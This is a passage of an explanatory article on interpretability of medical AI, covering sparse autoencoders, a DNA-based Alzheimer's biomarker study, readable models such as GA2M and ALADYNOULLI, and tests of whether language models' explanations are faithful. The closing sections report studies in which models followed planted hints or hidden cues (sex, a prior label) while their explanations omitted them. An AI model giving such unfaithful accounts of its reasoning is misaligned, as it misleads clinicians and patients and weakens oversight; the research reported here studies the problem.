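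The test of the names was inconclusive. Warfarin slows blood clotting and raises a measurement called INR. The researchers simulated the futures of 200 patients with and without warfarin, then repeated the simulation after suppressing the internal features they had matched to high INR. If the names were right, warfarin should then have raised the simulated INR by less. In three of the four versions of the test, warfarin's effect changed more than it did on average when they suppressed random features, but in one of those three it grew instead of shrinking. The largest change was −0.140, compared with an average of −0.055 for the random sets, but some random sets also came close to −0.14. No version gave a result clearly outside the range of results from the random sets.

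### A different list each time

An autoencoder starts training from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce different lists of concepts. Sainsbury and colleagues trained theirs three times on the same outpatient activity and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At layer 6, only 21% of the internal features had a match above 0.7 in every run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found the same problem in a larger model, the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of about 131,000 internal features reappeared across runs. Top-k autoencoders varied more than those trained with a sparsity penalty.

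The two-unit example shows one way this can happen. If A and B often occur together, an autoencoder could learn (0.5, 0.87) as a single direction for the pair. The penalty for a record with both would then be λ instead of 2λ, and the reconstruction would still be perfect. One run might therefore find "diabetes" and "high blood pressure" while another finds "diabetes with high blood pressure". Both lists describe the activity correctly, but neither shows that those concepts are the model's basic units.

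*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that groups of internal features can be more stable than single ones. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same field with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west, and both pairs cover the whole field. A stable group therefore gives some reason to trust the information its features carry together, but not the meaning given to any one of them.

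Some newer autoencoders learn more consistent features when training is repeated. *Aligned Training* (2026) traces part of the instability to an autoencoder's use of separate weights for reading the activity and rebuilding it, and reports better agreement between runs when training aligns the two sets of weights. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) restricted each internal feature to a few measurements and particular periods of an intensive-care stay. When they repeated the whole training process, matched directions had an average similarity of 0.724. This isn't directly comparable with the 21% above, which counts matches over a threshold. They also found that removing concepts in order of estimated importance changed the predictions more than removing them in random order, which is better evidence that a model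 relies on its internal features than the warfarin test provided.

Two long lists of directions will contain some similar pairs by chance, so any comparison between runs also needs an estimate of how much matching chance alone would produce. *ECG-InterpBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that read recordings of the heart's electrical activity, therefore compares the matches between runs with random matches.

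### Ten numbers from a scan

Results from medical images look stronger at first. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (March 2026), Wesp, Holland and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activity of two image models, BiomedParse and DINOv3. They used 909,873 image slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans and kept all scans from three of the ten institutions for testing. With only ten internal features, they recovered 87.8% of BiomedParse's performance and 82.4% of DINOv3's.

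These percentages are shares of an AUC, so they overstate how much the ten internal features preserve. BiomedParse's original activity scored 0.907, so ten features scored about 0.80. Random guessing scores 0.5, which would count as recovering 55%. Measured from 0.5 upwards, the ten features kept about 73% of the model's advantage over guessing, which is still a lot for ten numbers in place of 1,536. However, the tasks concerned anatomy, such as which part of the body an image shows, and the dataset left out scans with disease, so the study doesn't show that ten features can capture the signs of a tumour.

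As a control, Wesp and colleagues used a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. Autoencoders reconstructed up to 91.5% of the variation in the copy's activity, about as much as for the trained model, but their internal features scored no higher than 0.651 on the anatomy tasks. An autoencoder can thus reproduce a model's activity accurately even when that activity contains little that is meaningful.

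MedGemma, a medical model that handles images and text, described each internal feature using five varied images from the 20 that activated the feature most, along with details such as the patient's age group and the type of scan. A separate run of MedGemma then received the same images and had to pick the right description from five. It succeeded for 70 of 100 features from BiomedParse and 83 of 100 from DINOv3, whereas guessing would get about 20 of 100 right.

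The test was easier than it sounds, because the 100 internal features were the most coherent by the researchers' own score and the wrong descriptions came from other features chosen at random. "CT of the abdomen" can easily fit a set of images better than "MRI of the knee" without being exact. The test also used the images that activated each feature most strongly, so it couldn't show whether a description fits when the feature is only moderately active.

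### Names that fit only the strongest examples

Suppose an internal feature is active in 1,000 records, and someone names it "pneumonia" because the 20 records where it is most active all belong to people with pneumonia. Only 400 of the 1,000 records involve pneumonia, so the name covers 40% of the activations, which is its *recall*. The dataset contains 2,000 pneumonia records in all, so the feature is active in only 20% of them, which is the name's *precision*. Both figures are poor, although the name fits all 20 records it was based on.

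O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, reduced this risk by drawing examples from each tenth of the activation range, from weakest to strongest. They then had a language model use each name to predict which new passages would activate the internal feature. They also describe *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. For example, a "pneumonia" feature might not activate for pneumonia after flu because another feature already represents that combination.

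An autoencoder's list of features can also miss concepts that the model has learned. O'Neill and colleagues cite a study in which the language model Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million features covered only about 60% of them. So a hospital can't conclude that a disease model doesn't use information about the X-ray scanner just because no feature is called "scanner". O'Neill and colleagues improved coverage by training autoencoders on medical text alone. These explained up to 20% more of the variation than general-purpose autoencoders did.

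Doctors' approval of the names is weak evidence too. Four clinicians rated 30 of Yeo and colleagues' names between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5 on average, but a plausible name may still not match the activity. The same researchers found that written explanations based on their concepts were better than those based on attributions. When they removed the names, the concepts no longer had a clear advantage, which means much of the benefit came from the names.

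### Searching for known and unknown concepts

Simpler methods often do better when researchers already know which concept they want. Peng and colleagues cite a test with 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features didn't outperform probes, which are classifiers trained directly on the language model's activity. This makes sense, because the features are computed from that activity and can't contain more information than it does. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

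Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. A probe for the hospital will usually work better than an autoencoder, but only an autoencoder might suggest looking for the hospital in the first place. This is a convincing reason to search, and it lowers the standard that internal features have to meet. An unstable, imperfectly named direction can still lead to a correct suggestion, though someone has to test that suggestion by other means.

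Researchers may also need autoencoders less than they thought. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses a recent claim by Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire that networks store concepts more tidily than the theory of superposition suggests. In preliminary checks of a large language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main function. Other researchers have questioned how big an advance this is, and the checks didn't involve disease models.

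### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

The best medical example of a search for unknown concepts also comes from Goodfire. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from January 2026, is the developers' own account of a pilot study on Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that Prima Mente built to analyse DNA. Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood, and a second network can use Pleiades' activity on these fragments to detect Alzheimer's disease. The researchers who trained the second network had samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

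Goodfire first used probes to read a fragment's length and methylation, the pattern of small chemical tags on the DNA, from Pleiades' last layer. The probes were accurate for both. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so Goodfire expected methylation to matter most. It then trained a sparse autoencoder and looked for the internal features behind the diagnosis using gradient attribution, which estimates each feature's influence from how steeply the output changes with that feature. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This estimate is weaker evidence than removing the nine features would be, but it gave Goodfire a hypothesis to test without Pleiades.

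For that test, Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidates. It ran the selection on 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the 11 candidates selected at least 90 times. A logistic regression on these 11 reached an AUC of 0.78 in 25 people from a separate study. The same procedure with methylation reached 0.55, and a combination of length, methylation and the types of cell the DNA came from reached 0.84.

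With only 25 people, these figures are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for length runs from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.95. For methylation it runs from 0.29 to 0.79, so the results don't establish that length is the better signal. If 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's, the AUC would be calculated from 156 pairs, each matching one patient with one person without the disease. Each patient would appear in 13 pairs, so a change in one patient's ranking could move the AUC by up to 0.08.

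No outside group appears to have published a test of Goodfire's 11-measure classifier. According to *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, the model's training data are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the work from the start, but they could test the logistic regression on new blood samples. The nearest independent support comes from *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, which reports in its published summary that DNA fragment patterns detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645 people. That result makes Goodfire's general idea more plausible but doesn't confirm its classifier, because the summary gives no measure of accuracy and fragment patterns include much more than length.

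### Laboratory artefacts and causes

Fragment length also depends on how the blood is handled after it is drawn. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, warn that the type of collection tube and the delay before processing can change the measured lengths. In one common type of tube, white blood cells release more of their own DNA as the sample sits. Freezing, thawing and preparing the DNA for sequencing can also affect the result. If clinic staff processed patients' samples later than volunteers', a classifier could appear to detect Alzheimer's when it was detecting the delay.

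Goodfire reduced this risk by ranking the regions within each person instead of comparing raw lengths. Ranking removes the effect of anything that changes every region equally, but not the effect of extra white-cell DNA if it changes some regions more than others. The result in the separate study is better evidence against an artefact, because an artefact would have to distort the comparison between patients and healthy people in a similar way in both studies.

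Goodfire also tested the combined classifier on people with Parkinson's disease and got an AUC of 0.51, which it takes as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a laboratory artefact in the Alzheimer's samples would probably be missing from the Parkinson's samples too, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A stronger test would be to collect blood from people with and without Alzheimer's in the same clinics, use the same tubes and processing times, and not tell the laboratory staff who has the disease.

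Other illnesses are another possible explanation. *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases* (Annapragada, Foda and colleagues, 2026) reports changes in DNA fragments across a range of conditions, including liver and vascular disease, in a study of 1,576 people. If Goodfire's Alzheimer's patients had more vascular disease than its healthy participants, the classifier could have detected that difference. The two groups in the training data were well matched by age and sex, but they could still have differed in their other diseases. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect a confounder or how the data were collected.

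If larger studies ruled all of this out, fragment length would be a real marker of Alzheimer's and could be valuable for diagnosis, but it still might not be a cause. The disease may kill cells in a way that leaves shorter pieces of DNA, and changing the length of those pieces afterwards wouldn't save the cells. Removing the nine internal features from Pleiades couldn't show whether fragment length is a cause either, because it would change only the model's estimate.

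## Can a readable model be as accurate?

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in a trained network. They can instead restrict a model's form before training so that people can read it. PREDICT is readable because it gives most features a single coefficient, but a straight line fits badly when risk stays flat until age 65 and then climbs. Several kinds of model allow more flexible relationships and remain readable.

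### One curve per feature

A *generalised additive model* (GAM) replaces each coefficient with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted risk, β₀ is a constant, and fⱼ is the curve learned for feature j. For yes-or-no outcomes, g usually converts the risk p into log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which keeps the predicted risk between 0 and 100%. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line.

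A GAM can't represent two features whose effects depend on each other. Its extension, GA2M, adds a term for each of a few selected pairs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A reader can view the term for a pair of features as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the risk. The training program first fits the curves for single features, then ranks every pair by how much of the remaining error it explains and keeps the best few. For the 14,199 pneumonia patients from the 1990s project, it kept 10 of the 1,035 pairs, which brought the model to 56 terms, including the 46 for single features.

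Caruana and colleagues, some of whom had developed GA2M, compared it with other methods on those patients and on a newer problem, predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of going home. The second dataset had 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 for testing and 3,956 features. The black-box models in the comparison were random forests and boosted trees, which each combine many decision trees.

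| Method | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The pneumonia ranking is uncertain because about 470 of the test patients died, which gives each AUC a margin of error of roughly 0.02 either way. But neither column suggests that GA2M gave up accuracy to be readable. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the 1990s network beat logistic regression on the same pneumonia data by only about 0.02, which would put it level with GA2M.

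Much of the gain over logistic regression came from the shape of the curves. For the logistic regression, doctors had divided age and the other numerical features into bands, such as ages 40–54 and 55–63. When Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The age curve for pneumonia stays at about −0.27 from 18 to 50 and reaches +0.35 at 86. With an average death rate near 10% and every other term at zero, a 40-year-old's risk is 7.8% and an 86-year-old's is 13.6%. The curve jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's insurance or how soon they sought care, and that doctors may have treated patients over 85 differently. The jump at 86 could also be due to chance, since the error bars are wider there.

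Another curve revealed a problem with the data. Risk was high at very low and very high heart rates, but no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Whoever compiled the records had apparently treated rates in that range as normal and entered them as zero, which they did for 91% of patients.

### Editing the asthma term

GA2M learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death, as the rule-based system and logistic regression had. GA2M shows this pattern in a separate graph, with one value for patients with asthma and one for patients without it. A doctor who sees that the graph gives a lower risk for patients with asthma can delete or redraw it.

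Suppose a patient's other terms add up to −2.0, which corresponds to a risk of 11.9%. The asthma term subtracts 0.4, lowering the risk to 8.3%. Deleting the term returns the risk to 11.9%, and changing it to +0.4 raises the risk to 16.8%. The doctor has to get the right value from other evidence, because the records don't show what happens to asthmatic patients without prompt intensive treatment.

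Either edit would probably lower the AUC on the original test patients, because those with asthma did die less often. A hospital that chose between the edited and unedited models by AUC alone would then choose the unedited one, which is dangerous.

Deleting the graph may also leave part of the pattern in place. The pneumonia records include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which often accompany asthma. If someone retrained the model without the asthma feature, those terms could take over part of its effect. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain already lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care is again the cause. Nobody had noticed either pattern in the original project.

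### Risk scores with whole numbers

A *point-based risk score* is simpler still. Doctors use one called CURB-65 to help decide whether someone with pneumonia needs to be in hospital. The patient gets one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and being 65 or older, and a total of 0 or 1 usually means treatment at home. Anyone can check the sum at the bedside, but a 64-year-old gets no point for age, while a 66-year-old and a 95-year-old each get one.

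Researchers traditionally made whole-number risk scores by fitting a regression and rounding its coefficients. Rounding each coefficient separately can produce a poor combination, so newer programs search directly for the whole numbers that fit best.

A simplified model can be almost as accurate as the original. In the earlier example with smoking and high blood pressure, ranking people by their exact risks gives an AUC of 0.695. Ranking them by a score with one point for each factor gives 0.693, even though people who only smoke (a 10% risk) and people who only have high blood pressure (6%) get the same score. Most people had both factors or neither, so the order of those two groups hardly affects the AUC.

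### Rudin's argument and the Rashomon effect

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who builds readable models, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. She disputes that readable models must generally be less accurate. She says simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on carefully prepared tables of meaningful features. Reading a model can also improve the next version by revealing mistakes like the missing heart rates.

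She objects to post-hoc explanations because they can't be completely faithful. If an explanation matched the black box in every case, it could replace the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, a doctor doesn't know whether the current patient is among the other 10%. This objection applies most directly to explanations that use a simpler model to imitate the black box. SHAP values add up to the prediction exactly, but as described earlier, knowing them isn't enough to tell how the model behaves.

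Rudin also gives practical reasons for preferring readable models. A doctor often knows something that isn't in the record and has to judge whether the model has already counted it. With PREDICT, the doctor can check by looking at the 12 predictors. Longer lists of inputs are also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 11% of forms with 12 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 73% of forms with 130 entries, roughly the number required by one score used in American courts.

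She proposes a policy that nobody should use a black box for such decisions when a readable model performs as well. Defenders of black-box medicine reply that doctors already prescribe drugs whose workings they don't understand, provided trials show a benefit. The proposal is modest, because it doesn't apply where the black box is clearly more accurate. But it requires someone to look for a readable alternative, which takes time and skill, and a company that charges for each prediction has little reason to pay for the search.

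Rudin's expectation that the search will succeed rests partly on the *Rashomon effect*. The statistician Leo Breiman named it after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. If L(f) is the average error of model f and f* is the best model available, the *Rashomon set* contains every model with

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

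where ε is a loss of accuracy too small to matter. The exact risks and the two-point score above would both belong to this set if ε allowed a difference of 0.002 in AUC. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model. Disease prediction favours large sets, because chance and unrecorded facts account for so much of who falls ill that many models reach the same ceiling. This makes a readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one.

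The same effect limits what a reader can conclude from a readable model. Caruana and colleagues also fitted a GAM to the pneumonia data using smoother curves, called splines. Its accuracy was closer to logistic regression's, so only slightly below GA2M's, but its age curve missed much of the detail in GA2M's. Someone with only the spline model would have had no reason to ask what happens at age 67. Each curve correctly describes its own model, but the small difference in accuracy is weak evidence about which one describes the disease.

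### Images, text and long records

The case for readable models is weaker when the data aren't a table of meaningful features, as with images. A curve showing how risk changes with the brightness of a single pixel would be useless.

A *concept bottleneck model* deals with this in two steps:

- ĉ = g(x)
- ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first model, g, estimates a list of named concepts from an image x. The second, f, predicts the outcome from those concepts alone and can be as simple as a risk score. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might be bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the outcome might be the severity of arthritis. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that entry and see how the prediction changes.

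Only the second step is readable. The network that detects bone spurs is still a black box and could rely on a metal marker in the corner of the image. It also gives its estimates as decimals, which can carry information about more than bone spurs. If it reports a 91% chance of bone spurs for one hospital's patients and 93% for similar patients at another, the second step can learn to use the "bone spurs" column to tell the hospitals apart. Training also requires people to label the concepts in many images.

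A bottleneck also discards any signal that nobody has named. With the retinal photographs, this would probably have made the predictions much less accurate, since the model limited to measured features distinguished men from women less accurately than the networks that used the whole image.

Boosted trees and GA2M tied on readmission, but both worked from the same table of 3,956 features. Those features included summaries of doctors' notes, which another process had already produced from the text. The tie therefore doesn't show how either model would compare with a network given the notes themselves.

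Some comparisons from 2025 and 2026 on long health records gave conflicting results. In Sainsbury and colleagues' study of FlatASCEND, the transformer's internal activity predicted deaths in intensive care with an AUC about 0.05 higher than a simple count of events did. That gap is large enough to matter, but counting ignores the order and timing of events, so a better readable model might close some of it. In Yan and colleagues' study of falls among older Scottish patients, the gap was only 0.005, but the readable model that came this close had 36 single features and 221 pairs. For diabetes, the blood marker HbA1c alone predicted better than Delphi-2M, so one good measurement can be more useful than a complicated model applied to a long history.

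### ALADYNOULLI

ALADYNOULLI is a model designed to cover hundreds of diseases with a structure people can read. It reduces histories of 348 diseases to 21 *signatures*, groups of diseases that tend to occur together over a lifetime (Mass General Brigham, *A New Model Reveals Hidden Disease Signatures and Predicts Health Outcomes*). Its developers applied it to more than 683,000 people, 427,239 in UK Biobank and the rest in two American collections (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Bayesian Framework Integrates Health Records and Genetics to Predict Risk*, 2026). Besides diagnoses and age, it uses 36 scores that each summarise a person's inherited risk (Topol, *Sarah Urbut*, an interview with the lead developer).

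The developers' *Aladynoulli Documentation* gives the formula for the probability that person i develops disease d at age t:

π(i, d, t) = κ × Σ θ(i, k, t) × φ(k, d, t)

The sum runs over the signatures k. θ is the share of signature k in this person's profile at that age, and the shares add up to 1. φ is the probability of the disease under that signature, and κ is a constant that adjusts the overall level. The model is Bayesian, so it combines the data with prior assumptions. These are that shares and probabilities change smoothly with age and that a person's genes shift the average level of each share.

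Suppose there are only two signatures, κ is 1, and a 60-year-old's profile is 30% cardiovascular and 70% other. If the yearly chance of a heart attack is 5% under the first and 0.2% under the second, the predicted yearly risk is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 0.2% = 1.64%. The cardiovascular signature contributes 1.5 of those percentage points, which a reader can see from the sum without a separate method.

The signatures also seem fairly stable. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the median signature kept 80% of its composition across the three collections. People with familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited condition that causes very high cholesterol, had more of the cardiovascular signature. This supports the signature's name, but these people get more heart disease, so they would have more of almost any signature made up of heart diagnoses.

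*R1 Q9*, a notebook published by the developers, compares ALADYNOULLI's accuracy with that of established risk scores. For heart attacks, angina and related heart disease over ten years, ALADYNOULLI had an AUC of 0.733 in 399,996 people, compared with 0.702 for QRISK3 and 0.683 for the Pooled Cohort Equations. The large sample makes this a solid result, but QRISK3 and the Pooled Cohort Equations were designed to predict strokes as well.

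For breast cancer, ASCO AI in Oncology reports a one-year AUC of 0.782, compared with 0.549 for the Gail model, an established risk score. Over ten years, the AUCs were 0.551 and 0.540, both little better than guessing. Much of the one-year advantage may come from diagnoses that doctors record while already investigating a possible cancer. That could still help speed up a diagnosis, but it is little help in deciding who should start prevention.

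The notebook also compares ALADYNOULLI with a model that uses only age and sex. ALADYNOULLI did better for 23 of 28 diseases and worse for the other five. The simpler model's AUC was only 0.52 for stroke and 0.53 for Parkinson's disease, which is suspiciously low for diseases that become much more common with age.

It is still unclear whether this structure makes a model less accurate than a transformer. Over the same 28 diseases, ALADYNOULLI's one-year predictions and Delphi-2M's published results both had an average AUC of 0.737, with ALADYNOULLI ahead for 15. But the models were tested on different patients, and their disease categories don't match. *R2* uses what it describes as a more principled match, comparing each ALADYNOULLI disease with every corresponding Delphi-2M diagnosis. ALADYNOULLI scored higher in 37 of those 82 comparisons. Delphi-2M's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.93 for diagnoses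 within the single category of heart disease, so the choice of match can determine which model scores higher. Over ten years, ALADYNOULLI's average fell to 0.622. Delphi-2M's was 0.70, but over a much larger set of diseases.

There is also disagreement about how readable the signatures are. In Dana-Farber Cancer Institute's *Clinical Risk-Assessment Model Predicts Future Diseases Based on Existing Patient Data*, Giovanni Parmigiani, one of the senior researchers, contrasts them with black-box deep learning and says they "capture the underlying biology in an interpretable way". A reviewer was less convinced, pointing out that the developers themselves had used labels such as "likely psychiatric". *Response to Reviewers*, a draft reply, concedes that names like "cardiovascular" are interpretations added afterwards. The internal features of a sparse autoencoder are also named afterwards, but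 ALADYNOULLI's predictions must pass through its signatures, and anyone can look up which diseases belong to each.

Readers have a lot to look up, because the table of φ has an entry for every pair of signature and disease, or 7,308 entries for each of the 52 ages in the developers' runs. The shares can also mislead because they add up to 1. A rise in someone's cancer share has to lower the others, so their cardiovascular share can fall even if nothing about their heart has changed.

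Vanderbilt University's *Unsupervised Discovery of Clinical Disease Signatures Using Probabilistic Independence* (2025) describes a larger signature model, with 2,000 signatures inferred from more than 269,000 records with 9,195 variables. Its developers assume that each signature reflects a hidden cause of disease, but readers can't confirm this by looking at the diseases a signature contains.

### Limits of visible terms

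A model with thousands of terms is readable only in pieces. The GA2M for readmission had 4,456 terms, so Caruana and colleagues sorted them for each patient by how much they raised the predicted risk, and showed the top six. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the first four terms were the number of hospital stays ever, in the past year, in the past six months and in the past three months. The other two were doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug.

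That list is easy to follow, but it covers less than a third of the prediction. This patient's log-odds are about 4.95 points above the average patient's, and the six terms account for 1.49 of those points. The rest is the combined effect of thousands of unlisted terms. The four counts of hospital stays also overlap, so each multiplies the odds by only 1.2 to 1.4, although together they triple them. SHAP had the same problem with two blood tests that measure one thing.

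A visible term also doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the feature. Another patient had a predicted risk of 93%, and the top terms were chemotherapy and related drugs. Doctors gave those drugs because the cancer was serious, and stopping them would not keep the patient out of hospital. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their curves as causal effects, and note that a curve can change when someone adds or removes a correlated feature and retrains the model.

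A readable model's parameters can be hard to recover, even for its developers. ALADYNOULLI's developers simulated data for 1,000 people using known genetic effects, then fitted the model to the data. The estimated effects had a correlation of about 0.80 with the true ones. After the developers rewrote the formula so that the genetic effects fed directly into the predictions, the correlation rose to 0.95. They also had to fix κ at 1, because the data determined only the product of κ and the genetic effects. Doubling κ and halving the genetic effects would have left every prediction the same, but would have changed the effects that a geneticist would want to interpret.

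## Does a language model's explanation give its real reasons?

Someone reading PREDICT's terms still has to work out what they mean. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, seems to save that work. A doctor can type in a patient's details, ask for the risk of a heart attack and the reasons for it, and get an answer in clear sentences.

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces the reader, *correct* if its medical claims are true, and *faithful* if it reports what determined the answer. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* takes the terms plausibility and faithfulness from the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. It argues that medicine needs faithful explanations, and that plausibility is important but not essential.

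Suppose a doctor gives a language model the notes of a 60-year-old man who smokes and has high blood pressure, and asks about his risk. The notes end with the label "high risk" from an earlier visit. The model answers that his risk is high because he smokes and has high blood pressure. A cardiologist would accept both reasons. But when the doctor deletes the label and asks again, the model calls the risk moderate. When the doctor restores the label and deletes the smoking and blood pressure, the model still calls the risk high. The explanation was plausible and correct, but it was not faithful because it left out the label, which determined the answer. If the next patient's label is wrong, the model may copy the mistake and give equally sensible reasons.

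A faithful explanation can also be medically wrong. One from the pneumonia network would probably have cited asthma as a reason for low risk.

### Testing stated reasons

Researchers usually run these tests on exam questions. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint:

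share mentioned = (switched and mentioned the hint) ÷ (switched)

The reasoning they check is usually a *chain of thought*, the steps a language model writes before its final answer.

Another test is to change or delete a fact in the prompt. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never sex.

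The first well-known tests date from 2023. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer always came first. This drew the models towards the first answer on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues altered the chain of thought itself and treated an unchanged answer as a sign that the model hadn't used that reasoning to reach it. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questioned how widely one of Lanham and colleagues' findings applied, because it came from a single family of models.

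### How often do models mention a hint?

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it 69.7% of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

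The higher figure doesn't show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in Young's test. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A second way of judging the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% overall.

These models write a long working text before the answer that users see. In a rough keyword count, signs of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. A patient who reads only the answer could miss a reason that the model gave in its working text.

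In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models, which mentioned hints in 20.7% of trials. This rate includes trials where the hint had no effect, so it isn't comparable with Young's. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, the models answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had noticed the hints and chosen not to report them. But the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could find it there when asked, even with no record of having used it.

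Telling the models beforehand to look for hints raised the rate to 100%, but it also produced apparent reports of hints in 68.2% of trials that had none. Some of these may be counting errors, because the detection program searched for words such as "hint" and "notice", which can also appear when a model says there is no hint.

### Hints in medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested three commercial models on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection based on American medical licensing exams. The hint was blunt, for example "The correct answer is option B". These are the results when it pointed to a wrong answer:

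| Model | Chose the hinted answer | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Explanations mentioning the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost none |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost none |

A user who says which answer is correct is close to giving an instruction, so it isn't surprising that the models followed the hint. Their failure to mention it is more worrying, because a referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis could influence a model in a similar way, and the doctor reading the explanation would see only medical reasons. Claude was more open about the hint but no better at resisting it.

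The same researchers also tried a version of the 2023 test, using three examples whose correct answer was always B. The models wrongly chose B in only 1–2% of cases. Newer models may not share this weakness of older ones, or three examples may have been too few to establish the pattern.

Five doctors and ten laypeople also rated the models' replies to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The doctors saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness between the models, but the laypeople rated all three about equally well. For the laypeople, how plausible a reply seemed was therefore a poor guide to whether it was correct.

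Medical benchmarks don't all define faithfulness in the same way. *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions with seven kinds of hint. Its printed formula counts the times a model switched to the hinted answer and acknowledged the hint, then divides by all hinted questions, including those where the model kept its answer. Suppose one model follows 10 of 100 hints and acknowledges all 10, while another follows 60 and acknowledges 30. The formula gives the first model 10% and the second 30%. Dividing by the number of switches instead gives 100% and 50%, which is closer to what a reader of the explanations wants to know.

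### Deleting the facts a model cites

Afolabi and colleagues also had each model support up to five reasoning steps with exact quotations from the question. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 MedQA questions by removing concepts the models had cited for their answers. Of the cited concepts, 23.3% changed the answer when removed. One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited both her facial features and her heart defect. Removing the facial features did not change the diagnosis, but removing the heart defect did.

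These low rates don't prove that the other reasons were false. Exam questions often give several clues to one diagnosis. If either of two clues is enough, deleting one at a time won't change the answer, even if the model used both. Bolla and colleagues also count "DiGeorge syndrome" as a cited concept whose removal changed the answer. But DiGeorge syndrome was the model's own conclusion and doesn't appear in the printed case, so it is unclear what they removed.

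They also report that deletions changed the answer less often when the model had been right (21%) than when it had been wrong (40%), and suggest that correct answers can come from shortcuts. A simpler possible explanation is that an unsure model may give a different answer when asked again, regardless of what is deleted. Consistent with this, answers that varied more between repeated runs also changed more often after a deletion.

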